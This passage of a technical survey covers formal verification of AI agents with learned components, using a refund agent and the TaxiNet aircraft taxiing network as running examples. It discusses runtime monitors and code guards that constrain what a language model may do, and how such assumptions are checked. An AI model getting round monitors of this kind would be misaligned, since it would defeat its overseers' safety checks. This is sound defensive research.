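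Neither guard settles P3 (payment can be reached), because the model may still close every case. Removing "close" as well would make P3 true, but then every request would end in a refund. The code could instead send a request straight to a human reviewer when the warehouse confirms that the goods are back. The path r, h, p would then make P3 true whatever the model does, but P4 would be false, because the shop would pay some customers without consulting the model. To prove both P3 and P4, the shop must either learn something about its model or remove the model's ability to refuse a refund.

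P6 stays unknown because it concerns the content of a message. If the code blocks any closing message that contains a sixteen-digit number, then "no closing message contains a sixteen-digit number" is true for every model. Moon and Varshney's method could prove this, since it covers conditions on an action's arguments. But personal data takes many other forms, and Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude properties that depend on what a text means. If the shop replaced the model's closing messages with a fixed text, P6 would be true, but the model would no longer write anything.

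| | Without guards | With both guards | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: no payment without prior approval | unknown | true | The only step into $p$ comes from $h$ |
| P2: every case is eventually closed | unknown | true | The model runs out of questions |
| P3: payment can be reached | unknown | unknown | The model may close every case |
| P4: the model is consulted before any payment | true | true | Unchanged |
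| P5: no record is opened before an identity check | false | false | The fault is in the code before $m$ |
| P6: no closing message contains personal data | unknown | unknown | It depends on the text |

The shop did not need to check P4 and P5 again. The two guards only remove options, so every completion of the guarded graph is also a completion of the original one, if we include completions with several copies of $m$. Any definite verdict on the original graph therefore also holds for the guarded one. The direct route from $r$ to $h$ adds a step, and any change that does so requires a new check.

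### Errors in the model of the system

All of these proofs are about a graph or a formal description, which can differ from the running system. Agentproof identifies human-approval nodes in LangGraph by checking whether their names contain "human". It therefore mistakes a reviewer node called `manager_check` for a language model and raises a false alarm. By the same rule, it would treat a language-model node called `humanize_reply` as a human-approval node, and could miss a path with no real approval.

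A graph can also include every step correctly and still omit something important. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes what can go wrong when several agents share data. In one constructed example, a flight-booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds writing the reservation request. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June. The agent books the flight for 14 June, even though each part of the system has worked as designed.

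The refund agent could fail in the same way. A reviewer approves a €40 refund, and another program changes the amount to €400 before the payment goes out. The path still passes through $h$, so P1 is true of the graph, although nobody approved the amount the shop paid.

Khan also found such faults in existing software, including a lost update in deer-flow (an agent application from ByteDance) and tool effects that occur in the wrong order in a component of LangGraph. In tests with GPT-4o, agents acted on outdated data in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of sessions, depending on the task. Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to be extreme, so these numbers show only how strongly the rate depends on the task. To detect faults like these, a model checker needs a graph that includes the shared data and the other programs that can change it.

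### Errors in the formula

A proof is also of little use if the formula does not express what the engineer meant. Xavier and colleagues give "deploy -> F approve" as a sample policy for approving software deployments, but this formula requires approval after a deployment, when it is too late. Their automaton enters the violation state only if a second deployment comes before an approval, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval passes. Their policy language cannot directly express "no deployment before approval" because it allows "not" only in rules that ban an event completely.

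A formula can also be vacuously true. For the document-retrieval agent that Moon and Varshney tested, the specification should have required the agent to read only documents on an allowed list. Their template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. In one version, the language model writing the specification left the tool-call field empty throughout. "Every tool call is on the allowed list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and nothing restricted which documents the agent could read. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three further tests meant to catch poor specifications.

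Their rule about files may also have a gap. It requires a path to satisfy `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`. If this compares plain text, `/work/../etc/passwd` satisfies it for the folder `/work`, although it leads outside that folder. Other code must then resolve such paths before the check for the proof to guarantee that the agent stays inside the folder.

Language models can translate plain-language requirements into formal ones, but they make mistakes that are hard to notice. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested such translation on simple planning problems, such as stacking blocks. GPT-4o translated 24.8 per cent correctly, and a version of Gemma 2 27B that the team had trained for the task translated 34.2 per cent correctly. Dantas and colleagues quote these figures as a range. Of GPT-4o's translations, 94.4 per cent described a solvable problem, but usually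 the wrong one.

Newer models do much better on these problems. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested about 60 of them and found that GPT-5.5 was right at the first attempt in 93 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 97 per cent. On harder problems that involve durations and quantities, 98 per cent of GPT-5.5's final translations passed every automatic check, but only 7 per cent matched the reference solution. The comparison is strict, so some of the others may also be correct, but passing the automatic checks is weak evidence that a translation is right. One of those checks was a language model acting as a critic. Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 verdicts from an earlier critic, GPT-4.1 mini, and agreed with only 13.

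Some requirements have no correct translation, because the formal vocabulary lacks the necessary terms. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals written by employees of their company. The models handled between 92 and 96 per cent correctly. Half of the goals were impossible to express, but each model still wrote formulas for two to four of them. The same mistake with P6 could replace "personal data" with "an email address", and the checker might then return "true" for a rule the shop never asked for. These studies all concern planning problems, so their error rates may not apply to temporal rules like P1.

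A simple precaution is to check each formula on a system that should not satisfy it. Checking "deploy -> F approve" on an agent that deploys once without approval immediately exposes the mistake in the formula. For P1, the shop can check the formula on its own agent before adding the guard. The verdict should be unknown, so if a checker returns "true", either the formula or the graph is wrong.

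## What would the learned component have to guarantee for an unknown to become true?

P1 (no payment without prior approval) is unknown because the model may or may not pay at once, which is easy to see in a graph with five states. In a larger agent, whether an action is safe can depend on everything the model chose earlier, so comparing pairs of completions would not help an engineer much. A single condition on the model that holds for exactly the completions that satisfy the property is more useful. An algorithm can compute this condition from the orchestration code and the property, without examining the model.

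### Splitting the proof in two

*Assume-guarantee reasoning*, a technique from the 1980s, checks one part of a system under an *assumption*, a condition on the rest of it. A claim of this kind is a triple $\langle A, M, P \rangle$, which means that any system containing $M$ that satisfies the assumption $A$ also satisfies the property $P$. Let $M_1$ be the orchestration code, $M_2$ the language model, and $M_1 \parallel M_2$ the two running together. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the simplest rule:

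$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A \rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P \rangle}$$

If the code satisfies $P$ whenever $A$ holds, and the learned component satisfies $A$ in any environment, then the combined system satisfies $P$. A model checker can verify the first condition. Proving the second, which engineers call *discharging* the assumption, is harder.

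Many assumptions would do for P1. "The model never replies" is one, but no shop would want a model that meets it. The *weakest assumption* $A_w$ rules out only what it has to. For every component $N$ that could take the model's place,

$$M_1 \parallel N \models P \quad \text{if and only if} \quad N \models A_w.$$

### Computing the weakest assumption

Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published an algorithm for safety properties in 2002, and Păsăreanu and colleagues adapted it to systems with neural networks. It works on graphs whose steps carry the names of actions. For the refund agent without its guard, the interface consists of the model's four outputs, *ask*, *review*, *pay* and *close*. The computation for P1 has five steps:

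1. Compose the code with the property's *error automaton*, which follows the run and enters the state *err* if a payment comes before an approval. At $m$, *ask* leads back to $m$, *review* to $h$, *close* to $c$ and *pay* to *err*. Then hide every action outside the interface, such as the code's own step r → m.
2. Propagate errors backward. If a hidden step leads from a state to *err*, that state becomes *err* too, because the model cannot stop the code from taking the step. Nothing changes for P1. If *pay* only put the payment in a queue that the code emptied later, the state with the queued payment would become an error here.
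3. Determinize. Because of the hidden steps, the same outputs may leave the code in any of several states. Merge those states into one set. A set that contains *err* becomes *err*, since the outputs leading to it do not guarantee safety.
4. Complete the graph. Wherever a state has no step for some output, add one to a *sink* state that allows everything. After a case has gone to review, for example, the code never consults the model again, so there is nothing to restrict.
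5. Remove *err* and every step into it.

For P1, the start state remains, with a loop for *ask* and steps for *review* and *close*, but no step for *pay*. The allowed outputs at $m$ are therefore any number of *ask*, followed by *review* or *close*. A model that asks forever is also allowed, because it never causes a payment. The guard that removes "pay" enforces exactly this assumption in code.

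The algorithm also reproduces the definite verdicts. For P4 (the model is consulted before any payment), no step leads to *err*, so the assumption allows any model behavior. For P5 (no record is opened before an identity check), the code breaks the rule before the model's first output. Backward propagation turns the start state into *err*, and removing that state leaves nothing, so no model could make P5 true.

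Assumptions often need some memory. Suppose the shop changes its code so that a reviewer can approve or refuse a case, which then returns to the model, and the model may pay. If the interface includes the reviewer's decision, the assumption forbids *pay* until there has been an approval. If it includes only the model's outputs, the case may be either approved or refused after *review*. *Pay* then leads to a set of possible states that contains *err*, so the assumption never allows the agent to pay. Păsăreanu and colleagues show that, in general, leaving actions out of the interface can only make the assumption stricter.

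### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried the method on an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the line. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

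Here $M_1$ is the controller and the plane's dynamics, and $M_2$ is the camera and the network. In the coarsest model, distance and heading each have three ranges (left, centre and right), which gives nine possible estimates. The team first checked $M_1$ with perfect estimates and found no errors, so any violation in this model requires a wrong estimate. They then let the estimates take any value and computed the assumption.

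This needed a change to the 2002 algorithm, which propagated errors backward only over hidden steps. The interface contains both the network's estimates and the plane's actual positions, which the dynamics produce and the camera reads. Suppose a wrong estimate makes the controller steer off the taxiway, and the next action is the reading "off the taxiway", which leads to *err*. The old algorithm would allow the estimate and forbid the reading, but the network cannot prevent that reading once the plane has left the taxiway. The new version also propagates errors backward over readings, so the assumption forbids the estimate instead. The proof that this is still the weakest assumption relies on estimates and readings alternating. In a refund agent, customers' messages would correspond to the readings, so an assumption could restrict how the model responds to them but not what customers write.

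At run time nobody knows the plane's actual position, since otherwise it would not need the network. The team therefore also computed an assumption over the estimates alone, for finer and finer divisions of the distance:

| Ranges of distance | Possible estimates | States in $M_1$ | States in the assumption | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
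| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 |

In the smallest version, the seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the plane can safely reach. The estimates are enough to track these because the modelled plane starts from a known position and each command has exactly one result. With wind or a slippery surface, the estimates might no longer be enough, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

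The assumption allows the network to make many mistakes. For example, the plane starts centred and straight, and the network may output "left of the line, heading right" forever, because the controller responds to that estimate by going straight, as it would to the correct one.

A second algorithm turns the assumption over estimates and actual positions into *local specifications*, which are rules about single images. For example, if the plane is right of the line and heading right, only a left turn is safe. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and a right turn would exceed the permitted angle. Three of the nine estimates produce a left turn, and the rule allows any of them. A network that satisfies every local specification also satisfies the assumption. The rules are slightly stricter than the assumption, but engineers can test them on individual labelled images instead of sequences.

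#### Why nobody discharged the assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues did not prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, and consider such a proof infeasible. It would have to cover a large network, the camera, the light and everything else that can affect an image. In a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu called this "difficult (impossible?)".

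They instead used the assumption as a monitor, which follows the network's estimates and aborts the run at the first forbidden one. Using PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, they confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either safety rule. They also proposed using the assumption and the local specifications as targets for testing and training networks, but left this to future work. Their industrial partner was already using the local specifications to help work out the network's requirements.

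A monitor that keeps stopping the plane is safe but not very useful. To estimate how often this would happen, the team measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and added them to the PRISM model. The probability that the network breaks the assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

The paper's appendix lists the error rates for one version. When the plane was left of the line, the network placed it in the centre 68 per cent of the time. If errors on successive images are independent, these rates imply that the monitor would stop about 8 per cent of runs by the second image and about half by the tenth. Independence is doubtful, because the camera films the same taxiway in the same light.

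Păsăreanu's group had earlier tried to work in the other direction, starting from the network. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed proving facts about a network on small regions of its input and using them as its contract. This left open how such facts relate to the safety of the whole system, which the weakest assumption settles. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), which Păsăreanu co-wrote, replaces the absolute guarantee with a bound on the probability of error. It builds a separate statistical model of the network for each environment condition, and the bound holds however the conditions vary during a run. The paper applies this method to aircraft taxiing and to a simulated small racing car. The 2023 talk listed "Assumptions for LLMs?" as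 its last item of future work.

### Black boxes and their replacements

The 2002 algorithm and its successor treat everything unmodelled as a single component and cover only safety properties. A shop's agent may contain two or three language models, and the shop may also care about P2 (every case is eventually closed), which is a liveness property. *Modeling, refining and analyzing Incomplete Büchi Automata* (Menghi, Spoletini and Ghezzi, 2016) describes a method for LTL properties of systems with several unfinished parts.

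A Büchi automaton is a finite graph in which some states are accepting. It accepts an infinite run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. An *incomplete* Büchi automaton also has *black-box states*, each of which stands for a part that nobody has specified yet. Inside a black-box state, a run may do anything for any number of steps before leaving by one of the state's exits.

The checker needs two searches for a run that violates the property:

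1. Delete all the boxes and search what is left. If a violating run exists, the verdict is false.
2. Otherwise, put the boxes back and search again. If a violating run exists now, the property is *possibly satisfied*, which is this method's name for unknown. If not, it is true.

The paper's example is a program that sends a message. It makes one attempt in the box $\mathit{send}_1$ and, if that fails, another in $\mathit{send}_2$. If both fail, it aborts. The property is that success eventually follows every attempt to send. No run can finish without passing through a box, so the first search, which leaves the boxes out, finds no violation. When the boxes are included, the run "start, send, fail, fail, abort" violates the property, so the property is possibly satisfied.

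Deleting the boxes makes "false" harder to obtain than in a partial Kripke structure. If the refund agent's engineer draws $m$ as a black box, every infinite run passes through it, so the first search cannot find a violation. Even P5 comes out as possibly satisfied, although the code breaks the rule before it reaches the model. This happens because a replacement for $m$ might have no path through it, in which case the automaton would accept no runs and every property would hold trivially.

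#### A constraint for each box

When a property is possibly satisfied, the method computes a *constraint* for each box. It starts from the graph that the second search explored and keeps only the states that lie on a violating run. For each box, it then collects the parts of the remaining runs that occur inside the box and the steps by which they enter and leave. A replacement for the box should avoid these behaviours.

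The constraint separates behaviours that would violate the property on their own from those that would violate it only in combination with another box's behaviour. For example, a replacement for $\mathit{send}_1$ that sends a message and then waits forever violates the property by itself, while one that sends a message and reports a failure violates it only if $\mathit{send}_2$ also fails.

For the refund agent and P1, the constraint on $m$ forbids taking the exit to $p$ unless an approval has occurred inside the box. This is slightly more permissive than the weakest assumption over the four outputs, because a replacement could contain its own human reviewer.

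A developer who proposes a replacement can check it against the constraint without rechecking the rest of the model. The replacement has to be an automaton, so the shop cannot submit the language model itself. It can submit the code that wraps the language model and leave the language model's reply as a free choice. A wrapper that never carries out "pay" passes the check for P1.

Menghi (2015) tested how much work this saves in the doctoral thesis *Dealing with Incompleteness in Automata Based Model Checking*, using 240,000 randomly generated cases with models of 10 to 100 states and three formulas. The property was possibly satisfied in 121,624 cases, about half. For each of these, Menghi checked a replacement for one box both against the constraint and by inserting it into the model and checking the whole. The two results always agreed. The check against the constraint was faster in 94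 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the formula. For $a\ U\ b$, it took 0.69 seconds on average, compared with 3.72 for checking the whole model.

Much of this advantage comes from easy cases. About 85 per cent of the time, the property was still possibly satisfied after the replacement, often because every relevant run also passed through other boxes. The tool can detect this with very little computation. When it had to do the full comparison and the replacement broke the property, the check against the constraint was faster only 58 to 66 per cent of the time. The times also exclude computing the constraint, which is worthwhile only if the developer tries several replacements. An agent's wrapper code probably changes often enough for that, but results from random graphs are weak evidence of how real agents would behave.

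### Proofs that explain "possibly satisfied"

A possible counterexample shows the engineer how a property might fail, but not why it has not failed already or whether it could fail in other ways. *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models* (Bernasconi, Menghi and colleagues, 2017) combines a three-valued checker with a theorem prover to provide this information. The framework, THRIVE, works on partial Kripke structures and LTL formulas. When the verdict is unknown, it returns a possible counterexample and a proof that no definite counterexample exists.

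The proof comes from the optimistic run, in which every unknown takes the value that favours the property. The checker searches for a violation by following the graph and an automaton for the negated property side by side. Wherever the search hits a dead end, THRIVE records a fact about the state that blocked it. It then combines these facts using three rules:

- If the required facts hold at all of a state's successors, the corresponding fact holds at the state itself.
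- If they hold at every exit from a loop, they hold throughout the loop.
- Facts about the same state can be joined with "and".

A proof in this style for P1 would use the refund agent's graph without m → p. From $c$ the run can only stay at $c$, so no payment follows. At $h$ there is an approval, so a later payment does not violate P1. From $m$ the run can only return to $m$ or go on to $h$ or $c$, and from $r$ it can only go to $m$. An unapproved payment can therefore happen only through m → p.

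THRIVE would not accept the graph with may steps directly, because it takes only partial Kripke structures. The evidence that such proofs help designers is limited to one simulated design of a medical software component. TOrPEDO, the tool that checked the vacuum-cleaning robot, later also returned proofs alongside its verdicts.

### Does an assumption only move the unknown?

One could object that none of this settles P1. By the definition of the weakest assumption, P1 is true exactly when the model meets that assumption. If nobody can show that it does, the shop has replaced one unknown with a logically equivalent one.

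If a language model samples from its whole vocabulary, "the model never outputs *pay*" is false, however rarely it outputs *pay*. Testing can show that the probability of this output is small, but P1 requires it to be zero.

The new unknown is easier to deal with because it is small, local and observable. The taxiing assumption has 7 states, while $M_1$ has 99. It also concerns only one component, so the shop can give it to the model's supplier, who can test against it without seeing the shop's code. The shop does have to recompute the assumption whenever that code changes.

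Observability matters most when the learned component is an agent. A violation of P1 is observable too, but it appears in the payment log only after the money has gone. A violation of the assumption is visible one step earlier, when the model has output *pay* and the code has not yet acted on it. ContrAgent, the system presented in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), builds on this. It expresses requirements as simple tests on tool calls, such as which tool the agent calls, how often and with what amount, so no second language model has to judge whether the agent complied. One example is a refund policy that requires approval before a refund and limits the amount. The contracts come from a reusable library rather than from an analysis of the orchestration code, so they are not necessarily the weakest conditions that would suffice.

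*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that returns a tool call only if the record of calls would still satisfy the specification with that call added. For P1, this amounts to discharging the assumption by enforcing it, as the guard does.

How far the reply goes depends on the property:

| | What the model would have to guarantee | Can the methods above derive it? | Can a finite log show a breach? |
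|---|---|---|---|
| P1: no payment without prior approval | It never outputs *pay* | Yes | Yes |
| P2: every case is eventually closed | It never keeps asking forever | Only with incomplete Büchi automata | No |
| P3: payment can be reached | It outputs *review* or *pay* in at least one case | No | No, but one paid case shows that it holds |
| P6: no closing message contains personal data | It never writes personal data in a closing message | Yes, but it only restates P6 | Only once someone defines "personal data" |

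The shop can make P2 checkable by requiring more than it needs. "The model asks at most three times" is a safety property, and a log shows a breach at the fourth question. P3 is harder to strengthen. "The model sends at least one of the next hundred cases for review" is also checkable, but a model that correctly closed a hundred unjustified claims would fail it.

For P6, the objection stands, because the assumption is as large as the property.

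## How much can checking or measuring the component itself settle?

P1 (no payment without prior approval) holds if the language model never outputs *pay*. A guard enforces this in code. A shop that wants its model to be able to pay would have to examine the model instead. It can analyse the arithmetic inside the network, or run the model many times and record the outputs. Analysis can give a proof, but so far only for networks much smaller than a language model. Repeated runs work for a model of any size and usually give a probability instead of a proof.

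### What a network verifier decides

A neural network verifier checks whether any input in one region can give an output in another. For a small network that decides refunds from the amount and the customer's past claims, the input region might be "amounts over €100" and the output region "pay at once". If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the property holds. If it finds one, the property is violated, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it does neither, the result is unknown.

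A tiny network adapted from Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, shows how an unknown arises. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$y_1 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \qquad y_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad z = \max(0,\ y_1 - y_2).$$

ReLU, the operation $\max(0, \cdot)$, is the standard building block of such networks. The way to prove something about $z$ with the least computation is to compute a range for each quantity in turn. Here $y_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $y_2$ between 0 and 2, so $y_1 - y_2$ lies between −2 and 1, and $z$ between 0 and 1. We cannot prove from these ranges that $z$ stays below 0.5.

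In fact $z$ is always 0, because $y_1$ is never larger than $y_2$. The calculation combined the largest $y_1$, which needs $x_2 = 1$, with the smallest $y_2$, which needs $x_2 = 0$. The same error occurs when the step-by-step semantics evaluates $d \vee \neg d$.

Splitting the region fixes this. Where $x_2 \ge x_1$, the difference $y_1 - y_2$ is exactly $-2x_1$, and elsewhere it is $-(x_1 + x_2)$. Neither is ever positive, which proves the claim. Verifiers that split repeatedly, a method called branch and bound, can settle any question about a ReLU network in exact arithmetic, given enough time. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU, so in practice most of their unknown results are timeouts.

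### What the verifiers can settle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools and 16 main benchmarks. By the sums of their tables, these contained 2,699 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one cost 150, and an unknown or a timeout scored nothing. The four leading tools did as follows:

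| Tool | Proved | Violated | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 124 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,370 | 1,055 | 17 | 257 |
| PyRAT | 1,072 | 1,018 | 2 | 607 |
| CORA | 908 | 946 | 20 | 825 |

The last column includes benchmarks that a tool did not enter. All 124 instances that α,β-CROWN left unresolved came from image classifiers, and 71 of them came from a single benchmark of 200 instances.

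Some of these problems can now be solved much faster than before. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify them, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances for the largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 125 of 200 for two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change, while the transformer benchmark leaves out instances that a simple method could prove. Still, language models are also transformers,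 and the benchmark's designers had already reduced the number of layers to make verification easier.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next edition, which had thirteen tools and 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN won again. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that its developers had Claude Code write over two months, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8. A new specification format allows properties that compare two networks, or two runs of one network. The largest network was still VGG-16, which has about one-fiftieth as many parameters as Mistral-7B, a small language model.

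#### Wrong proofs

A counterexample is easy to check, but the competition does not yet require evidence for a "proved" result. Kaulen and colleagues name such evidence as a long-term goal. Every property in one 2025 benchmark had a hidden counterexample, so any "proved" result there was wrong. NeuralSAT wrongly reported "proved" on 12 of 50 instances, and CORA did so on 18.

Rounding is another problem, because verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers while the network runs on hardware that rounds. The organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the 2025 results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth (the table above uses the tolerance). On one image benchmark, a tool called NNV came first under strict scoring with 190 proofs. With the tolerance, 19 of these proofs counted as wrong and NNV came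 last.

Under the 2026 rules, if a counterexample's input is valid but its output falls short of violating the property by up to 0.0001, the tool that found it gets its points, but the organisers do not count it against a tool that proved the property. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the network would do best to record such a case as unknown.

#### What the region leaves out

Even a correct proof covers only the specified input region. For the taxiing network TaxiNet, that region would have to include every image the camera could take. A competition benchmark about the same kind of taxiing task avoids this problem by replacing the camera with a second network. That network generates an image from just four numbers: the plane's position, its heading and two values representing changes in the surroundings. The leading tools settled all 60 instances of the benchmark. Their results apply to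 images the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

The benchmark closest to the refund agent has two small sentence classifiers, one for questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot and one for medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning and took the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier has to show that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

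α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, with 433 proved and 647 violated. Neither result translates directly into a fact about sentences. A violation may be a point in the box that no sentence produces, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box. The language model that produces the numbers is also unverified.

A shop could train a classifier like this to block closing messages that contain personal data, and then verify it. The verification would establish how the classifier treats certain boxes of numbers. P6 (no closing message contains personal data) would still depend on whether every message with personal data falls into one of those boxes.

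### Networks that act repeatedly

An agent uses its network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. Hosseini and colleagues verify such systems against properties written in LTL, the temporal logic of single runs. Their networks update their memory at each step, and the environment may respond in several ways.

An algorithm can always decide whether a property holds if the property looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, but the problem is undecidable for full LTL. Unlike in ordinary model checking, which always terminates, the state here consists of real numbers, so there are infinitely many states and a run may never return to one it has visited.

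The team therefore uses three partial methods:

- *Unrolling* follows all runs for a fixed number of steps.
- *Lasso search* looks for a run that comes back to exactly the same state, memory included, without having reached the goal. Such a run can repeat forever.
- *Invariant search* looks for a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step leaves. If the property holds throughout the set, it always holds.

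Each can give only certain answers, and returns "unknown" when it fails to find what it is looking for:

| | "Always" true | "Always" false | "Eventually" true | "Eventually" false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lasso search | no | no | no | yes |
| Invariant search | yes | no | no | yes |

The experiments used very small networks on control problems from standard libraries. In one problem, a cart has to keep a pole upright forever, with four limits on how far the pole may lean. A network with two layers of 16 nodes passed for all four limits, each in under 12 seconds, while a network with one layer of 16 nodes failed for all four, each in under three seconds.

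A single layer of 32 nodes was harder. The tool proved the tightest limit in 41 seconds, but timed out after 10,000 seconds on two of the looser ones. Those two follow from the tightest limit, since a pole that never leans by more than 4.5 degrees never leans by more than 6. An engineer can settle them from that result, which is worth trying before running the tool for longer.

Checking further ahead takes more computation. Suppose the tiny network above also adds the previous $z$ to each new one. The simple ranges then allow $z$ to reach 2 after two steps and 3 after three, although its actual value stays at 0. In a simulated moon landing, the tool used ranges of this kind to prove every property up to two steps ahead almost instantly, but it nearly always needed an exact calculation for later steps. Checking ten steps took between 396 and 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 for the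 best earlier method.

These methods would be hard to apply to the refund agent even if its model were small enough, because they need the environment as a set of linear formulas, and nobody has such formulas for customers. Lasso search is also poorly suited to checking P2 (every case is eventually closed). A model that keeps asking for details adds to the conversation each time, so it never returns to exactly the same state until its context window is full.

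### Asking a language model at every state

If the environment has few states, one can query the model in each of them instead of analysing the network's arithmetic. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a checker that does this. Starting from the initial state, it sends the model a prompt describing the state and reads an action from the reply. It adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the procedure for each of them. The probabilistic model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of the bad outcome. The size of the network does not matter, because the checker uses only the model's replies.

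The team tried five small models on three simple games. In the first, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In the second, a walker crosses a frozen lake with holes and slips sideways two times out of three. In the third, a trader must not go bankrupt. For comparison, the last row shows policies trained on each game by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Taxi out of fuel | Walker in the water | Trader bankrupt |
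|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained policy | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading. Its graph has four states, and the goal is six moves from the start, so Mistral never reaches it. The four states and ten transitions are consistent with a model that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge. A refund model that closes every case satisfies P1 in the same way.

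DeepSeek's probability of 0 for the taxi describes the model together with the code that reads its replies. In two of the six states that the taxi reached, the checker found no valid action in the reply, in which case the software can fall back on a default. This combination is the right thing to measure for an agent, but a change to the code could change the result.

For the language models, the graphs that the checker finished had between 4 and 691 states, and the checker spent most of its time waiting for the models' replies. DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake, or about fifteen minutes per state. The models are small and old by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what newer models would do. The method's restrictions would still apply to those models.

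Gross and colleagues fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply, and each prompt contains only the current state. In the refund agent's graph, one query would then make one of the four may steps at $m$ certain and remove the other three. But the query tests only one of the many conversations that $m$ stands for. To cover the rest, the checker would need a separate state for every message a customer might write. The approach suits agents whose code gives the model no free text, only a few fields with a few possible values each.

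### Following the text

The other method from the same group works on the text itself. It followed "The player won because" for five tokens and put all unlikely continuations into end states. Its graphs had between 11 and 260,351 states, depending mostly on how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few tokens.

In a test concerning copyright, Gross and colleagues gave two versions of Google's Gemma model the opening words of *Lolita* and followed the text for five tokens. This time, they kept enough tokens at each step to cover 90 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of five. The probability of closely matching the novel was 0.06 for the smaller model, Gemma-2B, and 0.33 for Gemma-7B.

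These numbers are lower limits, because some of the discarded text may also match the novel. If each step kept exactly 90 per cent, five steps kept $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent, and discarded 41 per cent. The true probability would then lie between 0.06 and 0.47 for Gemma-2B, and between 0.33 and 0.74 for Gemma-7B. The upper ends are higher where the five-token limit took effect before a step reached 90 per cent.

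Suppose a publisher demands that at most one continuation in ten match the novel. Gemma-7B fails whatever the discarded part contains, but the result for Gemma-2B is unknown.

The discarded text may matter less than it would in the worst case. In one comparison over two tokens, raising the maximum from 9 tokens per step to 32,000 enlarged the graph from 499 states to 9,637, but the probability of a male-associated word rose only from 0.004 to 0.005. This is reassuring about typical text but not about the rare events that a safety property has to exclude.

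### Probabilities with a lower and an upper end

The publisher's question has the general form of a three-valued check with probabilities. In an ordinary Markov chain, each step has one probability. In an *interval Markov chain*, each step $s \to t$ has a lower end $l(s,t)$ and an upper end $u(s,t)$. A completion picks a probability for every step so that

$$l(s,t) \le p(s,t) \le u(s,t) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_t p(s,t) = 1 \ \text{ for every } s.$$

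May and must steps are special cases. A step certainly exists if the lower end of its interval is above 0, and it may or may not exist if the lower end is 0 and the upper end is positive.

Let $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest probability that any completion gives to some event. The requirement "the event has probability at most $c$" is then

- true if $P_{\max} \le c$,
- false if $P_{\min} > c$,
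- unknown otherwise.
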